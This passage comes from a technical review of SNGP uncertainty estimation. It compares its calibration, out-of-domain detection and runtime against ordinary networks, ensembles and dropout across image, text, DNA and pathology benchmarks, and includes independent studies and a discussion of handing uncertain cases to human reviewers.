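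The corrupted CIFAR test sets cover 15 kinds of corruption, each at five severity levels. All results are averages over ten random seeds. The ensembles contain ten networks, or five for bacterial DNA. Monte Carlo dropout uses ten passes per input.

Both papers include two ablations, DNN-SN (spectral normalization with an ordinary head) and DNN-GP (the GP head without spectral normalization). Unless stated otherwise, the figures below are from the 2022 paper.

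### Calibration on corrupted images

| Dataset | Model | Clean accuracy | Corrupted accuracy | Clean ECE | Corrupted ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary network | 95.8% | 79.0% | 0.028 | 0.153 |
| CIFAR-10 | SNGP | 95.7% | 79.3% | 0.017 | 0.099 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ensemble | 96.4% | 80.4% | 0.011 | 0.092 |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary network | 80.4% | 55.0% | 0.107 | 0.258 |
| CIFAR-100 | SNGP | 80.3% | 55.3% | 0.030 | 0.060 |
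| CIFAR-100 | Ensemble | 82.5% | 57.6% | 0.041 | 0.146 |
| ImageNet | Ordinary network | 76.2% | 40.5% | 0.032 | 0.103 |
| ImageNet | SNGP | 76.1% | 41.1% | 0.013 | 0.045 |
| ImageNet | Ensemble | 77.9% | 44.9% | 0.017 | 0.047 |

SNGP barely changes accuracy but reduces calibration error on all three datasets, most of all on corrupted CIFAR-100 images. Both SNGP and the ordinary network classify 55% of those images correctly. If their calibration error is entirely overconfidence, the ordinary network's average confidence is about 81% and SNGP's is about 61%.

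On corrupted images, SNGP was slightly worse calibrated than the ensemble on CIFAR-10, much better on CIFAR-100 and about equal on ImageNet. Monte Carlo dropout matched SNGP on CIFAR-10 (0.099) and ImageNet (0.046), but not on CIFAR-100 (0.136).

The ensemble's advantage in accuracy was largest on corrupted ImageNet images, at almost four percentage points. The ensemble also had lower NLL on those images and on all three clean test sets, but SNGP had lower NLL on both corrupted CIFAR sets.

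Some of SNGP's advantage may come from tuning rather than from distance awareness. Liu and colleagues tuned its kernel amplitude, which works much like a temperature, on held-out data, but they did not compare SNGP with an ordinary network that used temperature scaling. Tuning the amplitude is unlikely to explain the whole advantage, because the 2020 version had no amplitude to tune and they still measured a lower ECE for it on corrupted data. On CIFAR-10 the ECE was 0.090 for SNGP and 0.153 for the ordinary network, and on CIFAR-100 it was 0.117 for SNGP and 0.239 for the ordinary network.

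### Near and far out-of-domain images

The next table gives the AUROC when the novelty score is one minus the maximum probability.

| Trained on | Out-of-domain data | Ordinary network | SNGP | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN (far) | 0.946 | 0.960 | 0.947 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN (far) | 0.799 | 0.846 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 (near) | 0.893 | 0.902 | 0.914 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 (near) | 0.795 | 0.798 | 0.814 |

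SNGP is better than the ensemble at detecting house numbers but worse at detecting near out-of-domain images. This fits Liu and colleagues' argument that ensembles of ordinary networks mainly add uncertainty near the decision boundary and may not change confidence far from the data. A photograph of an unfamiliar animal probably has features that lie among those of the known classes, where networks trained from different starting points can disagree.

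Gillis and Trappenberg summarise these results as showing that SNGP matches an ensemble's calibration and out-of-domain detection with close to the computation of a single pass. This fairly describes the results on corrupted and far out-of-domain images but overstates those on near out-of-domain images.

IsoMax+, a single network trained with a loss based on distances to a learned prototype of each class, was better than SNGP at detecting CIFAR-100 images after training on CIFAR-10. Its AUROC was 0.918, higher than the ensemble's. However, its probabilities were extremely underconfident, with an ECE of 0.525 on clean images. When trained on CIFAR-100, it was three percentage points less accurate than the ordinary network and worse at both detection tasks.

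The 2020 results were more favourable to SNGP, which beat the ensemble even on near out-of-domain data. For the CIFAR-10 networks, SNGP had an AUPR of 0.905 and the ensemble 0.888. For the CIFAR-100 networks, the figures were 0.801 and 0.780. They are not directly comparable with the AUROCs above because the 2020 experiments used a different novelty score as well as a different metric.

The 2020 result for CIFAR-10 against SVHN looks especially unreliable. SNGP had an AUPR of 0.990 and the ordinary network only 0.781, but DNN-SN, which has the same softmax head as the ordinary network, reached 0.974. In 2022, the ordinary network and DNN-SN were almost equal on this task with every novelty score, so the ordinary network's low 2020 figure probably exaggerates SNGP's advantage.

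### Chatbot requests and bacterial DNA

The table includes both ablations, because the two parts of SNGP work together on these tasks.

| Model | CLINC accuracy | CLINC ECE | CLINC AUROC | DNA accuracy | DNA ECE | DNA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 96.5% | 0.024 | 0.897 | 84.4% | 0.049 | 0.640 |
| DNN-SN | 95.4% | 0.037 | 0.922 | 85.6% | 0.025 | 0.658 |
| DNN-GP | 95.9% | 0.075 | 0.941 | 85.2% | 0.041 | 0.654 |
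| SNGP | 96.6% | 0.014 | 0.969 | 85.7% | 0.019 | 0.672 |
| Ensemble | 97.5% | 0.013 | 0.964 | 87.2% | 0.014 | 0.671 |

When a familiar request from CLINC is paired with an out-of-scope one, the ordinary network gives the familiar request the higher novelty score in about 10% of pairs. SNGP does so in about 3%, which is as good as the ensemble of ten. Using only spectral normalization or only the Gaussian process layer improves detection but makes calibration worse, while using both improves detection and calibration.

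The calibration figures for CLINC are harder to interpret than the AUROC. Liu and colleagues computed them on in-domain and out-of-scope requests together, but an out-of-scope request has no correct class among the 150 services.

The training schedule could also explain part of the difference on CLINC. Liu and colleagues trained SNGP for 40 epochs with a learning rate of 0.00005, but report 150 epochs and a rate of 0.0001 for the original BERT model. If the ordinary network and the ablations used the longer schedule, SNGP may have benefited from shorter training, since long training tends to make a network more overconfident.

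For the DNA task, Liu and colleagues trained on ten classes of bacteria and tested detection on 60 classes discovered later. They sampled 100,000 sequences from the new classes and 100,000 from the known ones. SNGP again matches the ensemble's AUROC, but no method does well. Even SNGP gives a known sequence a higher novelty score than an unknown one in about a third of pairs. Because most real sequences can come from unknown classes, a threshold on this score would miss many of them.

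Spectral normalization helps on both tasks, even though the distance-preservation theorem covers neither network as a whole. In BERT, SNGP differs from DNN-GP only in capping the spectral norm of the pooling layer. The DNA network consists of a convolutional layer with 2,000 filters, a max-pooling layer and a dense layer with 2,000 units, without residual connections. Its spectral norm bound is 10, the loosest in the paper.

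On the DNA task, spectral normalization alone also raises accuracy by more than a percentage point and halves the calibration error. These gains look more like the effect of ordinary regularization than of distance preservation. They also fit the earlier calculation, which found the tuned amplitude for this task too small for the GP variance to change the probabilities much.

### Conflicting evidence on spectral normalization for images

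For images, the papers give different answers about whether the GP head needs spectral normalization. These are the results for CIFAR-10:

| Model | Corrupted accuracy, 2020 | Corrupted accuracy, 2022 | Corrupted ECE, 2020 | Corrupted ECE, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 72.9% | 79.0% | 0.153 | 0.153 |
| DNN-SN | 72.5% | 79.1% | 0.178 | 0.150 |
| DNN-GP | 71.7% | 79.1% | 0.175 | 0.100 |
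| SNGP | 74.6% | 79.3% | 0.090 | 0.099 |

In the 2020 results, spectral normalization and the GP output layer each made calibration worse than in the ordinary network when used alone, and only the combination improved it. This would be expected if a GP output layer is useless without hidden layers that preserve distances. In the 2022 results, however, the GP output layer alone achieved nearly all of the improvement.

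The same change appears on CIFAR-100, where adding spectral normalization to the GP head reduced ECE on corrupted data from 0.166 to 0.117 in the 2020 paper. In the 2022 paper, ECE was 0.059 without spectral normalization and 0.060 with it. On ImageNet, which only the 2022 paper covers, ECE on corrupted data was 0.049 for DNN-GP and 0.045 for SNGP, a negligible difference given the reported spread of 0.012 for SNGP.

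The detection results follow the same pattern. In 2022, SNGP and DNN-GP had the same AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 (0.902), and DNN-GP was slightly ahead for CIFAR-10 against SVHN (0.964 compared with 0.960). The largest difference in SNGP's favour was for CIFAR-100 against SVHN (0.846 compared with 0.835). If the reported spreads of about 0.02 are standard deviations over the ten seeds, even that difference could easily be due to chance.

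Both sets of CIFAR experiments used the same architecture, a spectral norm bound of 6 and 1,024 random features, but several other choices changed:

| | 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel amplitude | No such setting | Tuned on held-out data |
| Class probabilities | Average of softmax over ten draws | Mean-field adjustment |
| Covariance | One matrix per class, from a moving average | One shared matrix, from an exact sum |
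| Hidden features before the head | Random projection to 128 dimensions, then layer normalization | Both steps available as options |
| Main novelty score | Dempster–Shafer | Maximum probability |
| Detection metric | AUPR | AUROC |

The changes in the last two rows cannot affect the calibration error, but any of the others could. Something outside SNGP must also have changed, because the ordinary network, which has neither a GP head nor spectral normalization, gained six percentage points of accuracy on corrupted images between the papers. Liu and colleagues do not identify which change closed the gap between DNN-GP and SNGP. Repeating the 2020 ablation with one setting changed at a time would help identify it.

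SNGP clearly beats both ablations on CLINC, but this result does not settle the question either. The 2022 figures for the single models, Monte Carlo dropout and the ordinary ensemble are identical to those from 2020, so they do not provide a new test under the 2022 settings. Bacterial DNA is therefore the only new task in 2022 on which adding spectral normalization to the GP head made a clear difference.

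### How much the novelty score matters

Liu and colleagues also compared four novelty scores on the same networks. The table gives the AUROC of each.

| Task | Model | Maximum probability | Dempster–Shafer | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | Ordinary network | 0.946 | 0.954 | 0.959 | 0.924 |
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | SNGP | 0.960 | 0.982 | 0.915 | 0.931 |
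| CIFAR-100 against SVHN | Ordinary network | 0.799 | 0.841 | 0.764 | 0.755 |
| CIFAR-100 against SVHN | SNGP | 0.846 | 0.894 | 0.533 | 0.712 |
| CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | Ordinary network | 0.893 | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.890 |
| CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | SNGP | 0.905 | 0.903 | 0.742 | 0.899 |
| CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | Ordinary network | 0.795 | 0.804 | 0.780 | 0.809 |
| CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | SNGP | 0.798 | 0.784 | 0.576 | 0.804 |

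The Dempster–Shafer score helps SNGP most on far out-of-domain images. For the CIFAR-100 networks, switching from maximum probability to this score raises SNGP's AUROC on house numbers by 0.048. Replacing the ordinary network with SNGP while keeping maximum probability gives about the same gain. The Dempster–Shafer score does not help SNGP on near out-of-domain images, and with it SNGP does worse than the ordinary network on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10.

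The plain Mahalanobis distance works much worse on SNGP's hidden features than on those of the ordinary network. For CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, its AUROC is 0.742 on SNGP's features and 0.891 on the ordinary network's. The AUROC is 0.767 for DNN-GP and 0.892 for DNN-SN, so the drop comes from training with the GP head rather than from spectral normalization.

The recovery to 0.899 with the relative distance fits the earlier explanation based on background features. Another possible explanation is that the Mahalanobis distance assumes every class forms a Gaussian cluster of the same shape, and a linear head may encourage such clusters more than an RBF kernel does.

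The plain Mahalanobis distance is barely better than chance at separating CIFAR-100 from SVHN. SVHN's house numbers are about as close to the class means as CIFAR-100 images are when distance is scaled by the spread within a class. This is consistent with SNGP's good Dempster–Shafer result, because the RBF kernel uses distances without this rescaling. SNGP's features are therefore not necessarily better for methods that use Mahalanobis distances.

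When each model used its best score, SNGP still led on three of the four tasks, and the ordinary network was slightly ahead for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10. The ordinary network also did best on texture photographs, where its Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.994, compared with 0.988 for SNGP's Dempster–Shafer score. In practice, though, the best score is not known in advance. With the default score, maximum probability, SNGP outperformed the ordinary network on every task, including textures (0.959 versus 0.902) and random noise (0.999 versus 0.981).

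### Combinations with ensembles, dropout and data augmentation

SNGP changes a single network, so researchers can combine it with methods that average several networks or alter the training data. The table shows how these combinations affect calibration.

| Model | CIFAR-10 clean ECE | CIFAR-10 corrupted ECE | CIFAR-100 clean ECE | CIFAR-100 corrupted ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNGP | 0.017 | 0.099 | 0.030 | 0.060 |
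| Ordinary network with dropout | 0.013 | 0.099 | 0.031 | 0.136 |
| SNGP with dropout | 0.009 | 0.055 | 0.128 | 0.116 |
| Ordinary ensemble | 0.011 | 0.092 | 0.041 | 0.146 |
| SNGP ensemble | 0.009 | 0.042 | 0.028 | 0.064 |
| Ordinary network with AugMix | 0.014 | 0.035 | 0.082 | 0.131 |
| SNGP with AugMix | 0.009 | 0.026 | 0.042 | 0.064 |

An ensemble of ten SNGPs matches the ordinary ensemble's accuracy on clean CIFAR images and has less than half its calibration error on corrupted ones. It also detects near out-of-domain images slightly better, with AUROCs of 0.920 and 0.819. Ensembling therefore makes up for SNGP's main weaknesses as a single model, but takes ten times the computation. An ensemble of DNN-GPs performs almost identically, so here too the benefit comes mostly from the GP head.

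Ensembling SNGP did not improve every result on CIFAR-100. The single model had a slightly higher AUROC on house numbers (0.846 compared with 0.838) and a slightly lower ECE on corrupted data.

In Liu and colleagues' tables, adding dropout to SNGP increases its calibration error on clean CIFAR-100 images from 0.030 to 0.128, although they write that adding dropout or ensembling improves all metrics on the CIFAR datasets. Dropout also increases DNN-GP's error, to 0.126. The error with dropout is larger on clean images than on corrupted ones, which suggests that the model is underconfident, because an overconfident model's calibration usually gets worse as the images degrade.

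SNGP ensembles also had poor calibration on two other tasks:

| Task | SNGP | SNGP ensemble | Ordinary ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, clean ECE | 0.013 | 0.039 | 0.017 |
| Bacterial DNA, ECE | 0.019 | 0.049 | 0.014 |

A likely reason is that averaging the predictions of well-calibrated networks produces an underconfident prediction. The confidence of the averaged prediction cannot exceed the average confidence of the members, but the averaged prediction is usually right more often than a single member. On ImageNet, a single SNGP has an accuracy of 76.1% and the ensemble 78.1%. If the members' average confidence equals their accuracy, the ensemble's average confidence is at most 76.1%, so its ECE is at least 0.020. Ordinary networks are overconfident, so averaging their predictions brings confidence closer to accuracy.

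Retuning the kernel amplitude for the combined model might fix the underconfidence, since a smaller amplitude raises confidence. Liu and colleagues list separate amplitudes for the CIFAR ensembles, which were well calibrated, but none for SNGP with dropout or for the ensembles on ImageNet and bacterial DNA. The underconfidence affects only the probabilities. On both tasks, the SNGP ensemble had higher accuracy and lower NLL than the ordinary ensemble.

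AugMix has the largest effect on corrupted accuracy. It raises SNGP's accuracy from 79.3% to 87.1% on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and from 55.3% to 66.4% on corrupted CIFAR-100 images. On CIFAR-10, AugMix also improves calibration more than the GP head does. An ordinary network with AugMix has a corrupted ECE of 0.035, compared with 0.099 for SNGP alone. On CIFAR-100, SNGP alone is better calibrated, with a corrupted ECE of 0.060, compared with 0.131 for the ordinary network with AugMix. Liu and colleagues point out that the corrupted images lie close to the augmented training images, so these gains may not carry over to other kinds of shift.

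They also use AugMix to test their explanation of why the GP head works. If augmentation helps the body preserve meaningful distances, it should improve DNN-GP. It does, but it improves ordinary networks by nearly as much. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, AUROC rises by 0.014 for DNN-GP and 0.012 for the ordinary network. This is weak evidence for the role of distance awareness.

They also claim that spectral normalization adds less to the GP head when AugMix is present, because both methods improve distance awareness. In the 2022 results, though, it adds little even without AugMix. For CIFAR-100 against SVHN, where it seems to help most, it adds slightly more with AugMix (0.015) than without (0.011).

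### Time per prediction

Liu and colleagues measured the time per input in 2020. The figures are in milliseconds.

| Task | Ordinary network | SNGP | Monte Carlo dropout | Ensemble of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.91 | 6.25 | 27.10 | 38.10 |
| CIFAR-100 | 5.20 | 6.94 | 46.79 | 42.06 |
| CLINC | 10.42 | 17.36 | 85.62 | 84.46 |

SNGP was five to six times as fast as the ensemble but 33 to 67% slower than the ordinary network, which is more than the "small overhead" that Liu and colleagues describe.

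The timings are rough, since the ordinary network took a third longer on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10 even though the two versions differ only in their output layers. Much of SNGP's extra time may be avoidable. On CIFAR-10, computing the variance with one covariance matrix per class takes about ten million multiplications per image, while the rest of the prediction takes around five billion in a Wide ResNet 28-10. Spectral normalization should add no time after training, because the network can store the rescaled weights. Yet DNN-SN took 5.20 ms on CIFAR-10 and the ordinary network took 3.91 ms, so at least part of the overhead probably comes from the implementation.

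## Independent tests and applications of the Gaussian process head

Tests by other groups support some of Liu and colleagues' results and contradict others. In a pathology study, SNGP was much better than an ordinary network at detecting unrelated images. In regression problems where the true uncertainty is known, a version of SNGP was one of the two best of 17 methods. But in a large image benchmark, SNGP did worse than an ordinary network at detecting novel images and at choosing which cases to hand over. None of the three studies measured calibration on shifted images, where Liu and colleagues found SNGP's largest advantage.

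### The probly image benchmark

In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) present a Python library of uncertainty methods and use it to compare more than twenty of them. For ImageNet, they took a ResNet-50 already trained on that dataset and fine-tuned it for 20 epochs. For CIFAR-10, they trained a ResNet-18 from scratch for 200 epochs. They averaged the results over three runs.

One of their tasks is selective prediction, in which the model abstains on its most uncertain cases and is scored on its accuracy on the rest, averaged over all abstention rates. The table's other columns give the AUROC for near and far out-of-domain images. Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU), the density-based method from the accelerator study, also uses a spectrally normalized body.

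| Method | ImageNet selective | ImageNet near | ImageNet far | CIFAR-10 selective | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.927 | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.993 | 0.872 | 0.912 |
| SNGP | 0.892 | 0.752 | 0.767 | 0.991 | 0.847 | 0.884 |
| DDU | 0.928 | 0.681 | 0.798 | 0.995 | 0.899 | 0.935 |
| Ten linear heads on one body | 0.902 | 0.681 | 0.733 | 0.994 | 0.502 | 0.498 |
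| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.935 | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.997 | 0.901 | 0.928 |

SNGP does worse than the ordinary network in every column and ranks 21st of 24 entries for selective prediction on ImageNet. Liu and colleagues had earlier found that SNGP beat the ordinary network at detecting both near and far out-of-distribution images in tests on CIFAR-10.

The settings may explain part of the difference. Hofman and colleagues used 1,024 random features and a spectral norm bound of 6, as Liu and colleagues did for CIFAR, but their prior precision was 1.0, compared with 0.001 in the original settings, and they list no tuned kernel amplitude. As calculated earlier, a prior precision of 1 can remove most of the contrast in variance if the network's predictions on its training data are very confident. Hofman and colleagues' random projections correspond to length-scales of 1 on CIFAR-10 and 20 on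 ImageNet, whereas Liu and colleagues recommend 2.

The novelty score is different too. Hofman and colleagues draw $M = 100$ sets of logits from the GP, convert each to probabilities $p_m$, and split the entropy $H$ of their average $\bar p$ into two parts:

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathrm{KL}(p_m \,\Vert\, \bar p)$$

The last term measures how much the draws disagree and is used as the novelty score. With two classes and a small logit variance $v$, it is approximately $v\,p(1-p)/2$, so it depends on ambiguity as well as variance. A familiar input with a probability of 50% and a variance of 0.1 has a score of about 0.012. An unfamiliar input with a mean logit of 4.6 (a probability of 99%) and a variance of 1 has a score below 0.008. The familiar input therefore ranks as more novel, even though its variance is a tenth as large. This problem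 should be smaller where the mean logit shrinks towards zero, as it is meant to do far from the data.

A further experiment shows how sensitive SNGP is to this choice. When Hofman and colleagues replaced entropy with a measure based on the Brier score, SNGP's AUROC for ImageNet against iNaturalist (photographs of plants and animals) fell from 0.781 to 0.567, while the ensemble's fell only from 0.815 to 0.785. With a third measure, which is above zero only if some draws predict a different class, SNGP scored 0.506, about chance level. Hofman and colleagues note that this measure works worst for methods whose draws rarely disagree. SNGP's logit variance was therefore probably small compared with the gaps between its logits, which fits the concern about the prior precision and the amplitude.

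SNGP may also have had too little training on ImageNet. It started from the original network's weights, which had been learned without spectral normalization, and was trained for 20 epochs with a new kind of head. This cannot explain the CIFAR-10 results, where every network was trained from scratch.

Better settings might close the gap, but the benchmark does not test this. The result still matters to anyone who plans to use SNGP without much tuning. The spectrally normalized body does not seem to be the main problem on CIFAR-10, because DDU uses the same kind of body and beats the ordinary network there. Hofman and colleagues recommend deep ensembles for good results across all tasks, and DDU when computation is limited.

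### Regression problems with a known answer

Detecting novel inputs tests an uncertainty estimate only indirectly. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, built regression problems in which the correct uncertainty is known. They kept the inputs of 13 real datasets but generated the targets by drawing functions from a known prior (a GP, an ensemble of trees or a small Bayesian neural network) and adding noise of a known size. For each training set, they could then work out which functions remained plausible.

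Their main measure of epistemic uncertainty is the expected squared error of a prediction $\hat y(x)$, averaged over those functions and excluding the noise:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(f(x) - \hat y(x))^2\right] = \mathrm{Var}[f(x)] + \left(\mathbb{E}[f(x)] - \hat y(x)\right)^2$$

If the plausible functions have a mean of 2 and a variance of 1 at some input, and the model predicts 5, the expected squared error is 1 + (5 − 2)² = 10. The variance of a GP head estimates only the first term, so it can be accurate and still leave out most of the expected error.

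The framework has 312 combinations of dataset, prior, noise and data coverage, with ten random seeds each. Wizgall and colleagues used rank correlation to compare each method's uncertainty estimates with the true values. The methods' average correlations for epistemic uncertainty ranged from 0.16 to 0.69. SNGP-Het, a version of SNGP with input-dependent noise, reached 0.65, and only a variational latent Gaussian process did as well or better. Every method's estimates correlated more strongly with the variance term than with the full expected error.

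SNGP-Het also separated epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty fairly well. Its estimates of the two had a correlation of 0.46, compared with 0.42 for the true posterior variance and noise. Methods had an advantage when the true function came from a prior similar to their own, but the best and worst methods were the same for all three priors.

This framework also provides the clearest independent evidence for spectral normalization. Wizgall and colleagues added it to eight other neural methods and used strong weight decay as a control, to check whether any regularization would have the same effect. For the four methods that estimate uncertainty from a single network's features, spectral normalization raised the correlation between the estimated uncertainty and the expected squared error by 0.10 to 0.11. Weight decay raised it by at most half as much. Spectral normalization also made the networks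 preserve local distances better, while weight decay had little effect on how well they did so.

These results support the distance-preservation explanation more directly than the image ablations by Liu and colleagues. But they come from small networks with at most four residual blocks, and Wizgall and colleagues did not remove spectral normalization from SNGP-Het itself. They also found no benefit for ensembles or Monte Carlo dropout, which estimate uncertainty from disagreement between predictions.

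### Novel inputs at a familiar distance

Wizgall and colleagues also trained models on chemical measurements of white wines and tested whether the epistemic uncertainty was higher for red wines. They then repeated the test with red and white wines matched for distance from the training data. The table gives the AUROC.

| Method | All wines | Matched for distance |
|---|---|---|
| SNGP-Het | 0.976 | 0.547 |
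| Gaussian process | 0.979 | 0.566 |
| Ensemble of networks | 0.968 | 0.666 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.982 | 0.537 |
| Classifier trained on both colours | 0.997 | 0.954 |

Red wines are generally far from white ones, so a simple distance measure is enough to detect them. Once the distances match, SNGP-Het detects red wines barely better than chance. The classifier's score of 0.954 shows that red and white wines still differ in their combinations of measurements. The ensemble detects some of this difference because its members disagree more about red wines.

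Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern, with SNGP doing better than the ensemble on far out-of-domain images and worse on near ones. Distance awareness is useful when novel inputs are far from the training data, but distance provides little information when an input is novel because it combines ordinary values in an unusual way.

In the wine test, SNGP-Het's uncertainty followed the true values within the white wines far more closely than the ensemble's did, yet the ensemble was better at the matched detection task. A low AUROC in the probly benchmark therefore does not prove that SNGP's uncertainty estimates are poor in general.

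### What a posterior over the head leaves out

The ensemble's advantage on matched wines is consistent with Gillis and Trappenberg's caveat that SNGP "does not capture between-mode epistemic uncertainty". A mode here is a region of weight space with low training loss. Networks that start from different random weights usually end up in different modes, separated by regions of high loss. Their predictions can agree on the training data but differ elsewhere because the networks rely on different features.

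For example, one network might recognise lorries by their wheels and another by their box-like shape, so they would disagree about a picture of a shipping container. An SNGP has no second network to compare with. If it had learned only about shape, and the container's shape features were close to those of lorries in the training data, its variance would be low.

*Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It compares two approximations, both of which treat the network as linear in its weights $\theta$ near their trained values $\hat\theta$:

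$$f_\theta(x) \approx f_{\hat\theta}(x) + J(x)(\theta - \hat\theta)$$

The matrix $J(x)$ contains the derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. A Gaussian prior on the weights then gives a GP with kernel $J(x)J(x')^\top$, up to a constant. If only the last layer's weights can vary, the kernel is the inner product of the hidden features, $h(x)^\top h(x')$.

The paper's theory covers randomly initialized networks whose width grows in proportion to the number of training examples. It finds that including all the weights gives a better fit only when there are far more examples than hidden units. In experiments, this advantage disappeared after training. The paper reports that the two versions performed equally well in regression, classification and language tasks, and that the last-layer version often rivalled deep ensembles. It concludes that epistemic uncertainty comes from how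 a network uses its features rather than from the features themselves.

The paper cites two criticisms of last-layer methods. Watson and others suggest that last-layer features can overfit, and Calvo-Ordoñez and others claim that a last-layer posterior misses uncertainty from earlier layers.

The comparison does not refute Gillis and Trappenberg's objection, though, because both approximations start from the same trained network. Slightly varying all the weights around their trained values does not produce a network that learned different features. The last layer may therefore capture nearly all the uncertainty near one solution, while both approximations miss the disagreement between solutions. The last-layer version often rivals ensembles, which suggests that this disagreement matters little on many tasks, but it does matter for the matched wines.

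### Ensembling the heads

Training several heads on a shared body takes far less computation than training several networks. Hofman and colleagues tested this approach with ten linear heads. On CIFAR-10, disagreement among the heads detected novel images no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.50 for both near and far images. On ImageNet, the heads did worse than the single ordinary network.

A likely reason is that the heads were nearly identical. With a fixed body, the training loss of a linear softmax head is convex, so it has no separate modes. A penalty on the weights gives it a single minimum, so different starting points lead to the same solution. Any remaining disagreement then mostly reflects how far training had progressed.

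GP heads would have much the same problem. SNGP's random features are fixed, so the loss is also convex in its output weights. Heads with different random features would differ more, but they would all approximate the same kernel, so much of their disagreement would be approximation error.

Gillis and Trappenberg describe several methods that make heads more diverse, including a repulsive term in the loss and a different loss function for each head. These methods could help with uncertainty about how to use the features, but they could not recover information that the shared body has discarded. Branching the network at an earlier layer gives each member more of its own features but takes more computation. Liu and colleagues found that ensembles of complete SNGPs, which share no layers, improved the detection of near out-of-domain images.

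### Pathology images from other sources

SNGP's best independent results on images come from Meleti and Nirschl (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Image Classification in Biomedical Imaging Using Spectral-Normalized Neural Gaussian Processes*. They trained separate ResNet-18 networks from scratch on microscope images of white blood cells and of amyloid plaques (protein deposits in the brain), and compared SNGP with an ordinary softmax network and with Monte Carlo dropout using ten passes. They based the novelty score on the maximum softmax probability. The table gives the AUROC for some of their test sets.

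| Trained on | Tested against | Ordinary network | Monte Carlo dropout | SNGP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | Blood cells from another laboratory | 0.957 | 0.959 | 0.981 |
| Blood cells | Colorectal tissue (2018 dataset) | 0.394 | 0.405 | 0.998 |
| Blood cells | Heart tissue | 0.386 | 0.495 | 1.000 |
| Plaques | Plaques from another dataset | 0.464 | 0.467 | 0.448 |
| Plaques | Colorectal tissue (2018 dataset) | 0.664 | 0.666 | 0.845 |
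| Plaques | Heart tissue | 0.857 | 0.858 | 0.961 |

The ordinary blood-cell network tended to assign higher confidence to heart tissue than to blood cells, which gave it an AUROC below 0.5. SNGP separated the two perfectly. This agrees with Liu and colleagues' claim that SNGP detects far out-of-domain images well, and the gains are much larger than theirs on CIFAR. Such a model could, for example, flag a slide of the wrong tissue.

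A more common problem in hospitals is a new scanner or a different staining method for the same kind of tissue. Only two of the twelve comparisons test anything similar. SNGP improved detection on the blood cells, but all three methods did slightly worse than chance on the plaques. Meleti and Nirschl point out that the two plaque datasets are visually similar and have the same class labels. High confidence on the second dataset may therefore be appropriate if the network classifies those images correctly. They do not report its accuracy there, so we cannot tell from the AUROC alone whether SNGP failed.

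On familiar images, SNGP was about as accurate as the ordinary network, with 98.1% against 98.4% on blood cells and 98.5% for both on plaques. All the calibration errors were between 0.003 and 0.006, too small to show a meaningful difference. SNGP took 6 to 12% longer per image than the ordinary network, a smaller overhead than Liu and colleagues measured in 2020. Monte Carlo dropout took six to eight times as long as the ordinary network.

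The study includes no deep ensemble and no ablation, so it does not show whether the improvement came from the GP head or from spectral normalization. It also measured calibration only on familiar images. According to Wizgall and colleagues, Postels and others found in 2022 that single-pass methods can be competitive at detecting novel inputs but poorly calibrated under shift. Gillis and Trappenberg add that the reliability of these methods depends on the architecture and training choices. SNGP's good calibration on corrupted CIFAR and ImageNet images may therefore not carry over to other data.

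### Handing uncertain cases to people

Selective prediction is a simple way to simulate handing cases to a person. In the probly benchmark, the average error rate on the ImageNet cases that the model kept was 10.8% for SNGP, 7.3% for the ordinary network and 6.5% for the ensemble. On CIFAR-10, the rates were about 0.9%, 0.7% and 0.3%, respectively.

These averages depend on both the model's accuracy and which cases it hands over. A classifier that is right 80% of the time would have a selective prediction score of 0.80 if it handed over cases at random and 0.98 if it handed over its errors first. SNGP could therefore have scored lower because it made more errors or because it was worse at identifying them.

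Better calibration does not necessarily improve the choice of cases to send to reviewers. If reviewers have time for 10% of cases, only the order of the uncertainty scores matters. With two classes, temperature scaling can correct the confidence without changing this order, so reviewers get the same cases. With more classes, it can change the order, sometimes for the worse. On ImageNet, temperature scaling lowered the selective prediction score from 0.927 to 0.914.

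Calibration matters more when the rule is a fixed threshold, such as referring every case with a confidence below 90%. Suppose a network classifies 800 of 1,000 cases correctly. If it assigns every case a confidence of 95%, none are referred and all 200 errors remain, whereas at 80% every case is referred. SNGP's lower calibration error on corrupted images could help with a fixed threshold, but the benchmark did not test this.

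The benchmark also leaves out reviewers' mistakes. Suppose a model refers 100 of 1,000 cases to reviewers and is right about 95% of the rest, which leaves 45 errors. If the reviewers are right about 80% of the difficult cases they receive, they add 20 errors, and the combined accuracy is 93.5%, compared with 95.5% for perfect reviewers. Referring mostly ambiguous cases may improve accuracy only a little, because people find those cases difficult too.

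In active learning, people label the examples that should improve the model most. Hofman and colleagues started with 1,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images and added 1,000 more in each of nine rounds. Averaged over the rounds, SNGP's accuracy was 73.9% with images it selected, while an ordinary network's was 79.4% with randomly selected images. SNGP may have been less accurate because it learns less well from small datasets, rather than because it selected worse images. On a letter-recognition dataset, SNGP's average accuracy was below 30%, while the ordinary network reached 93% with random selection. Such a large gap suggests SNGP failed to train properly with these settings.
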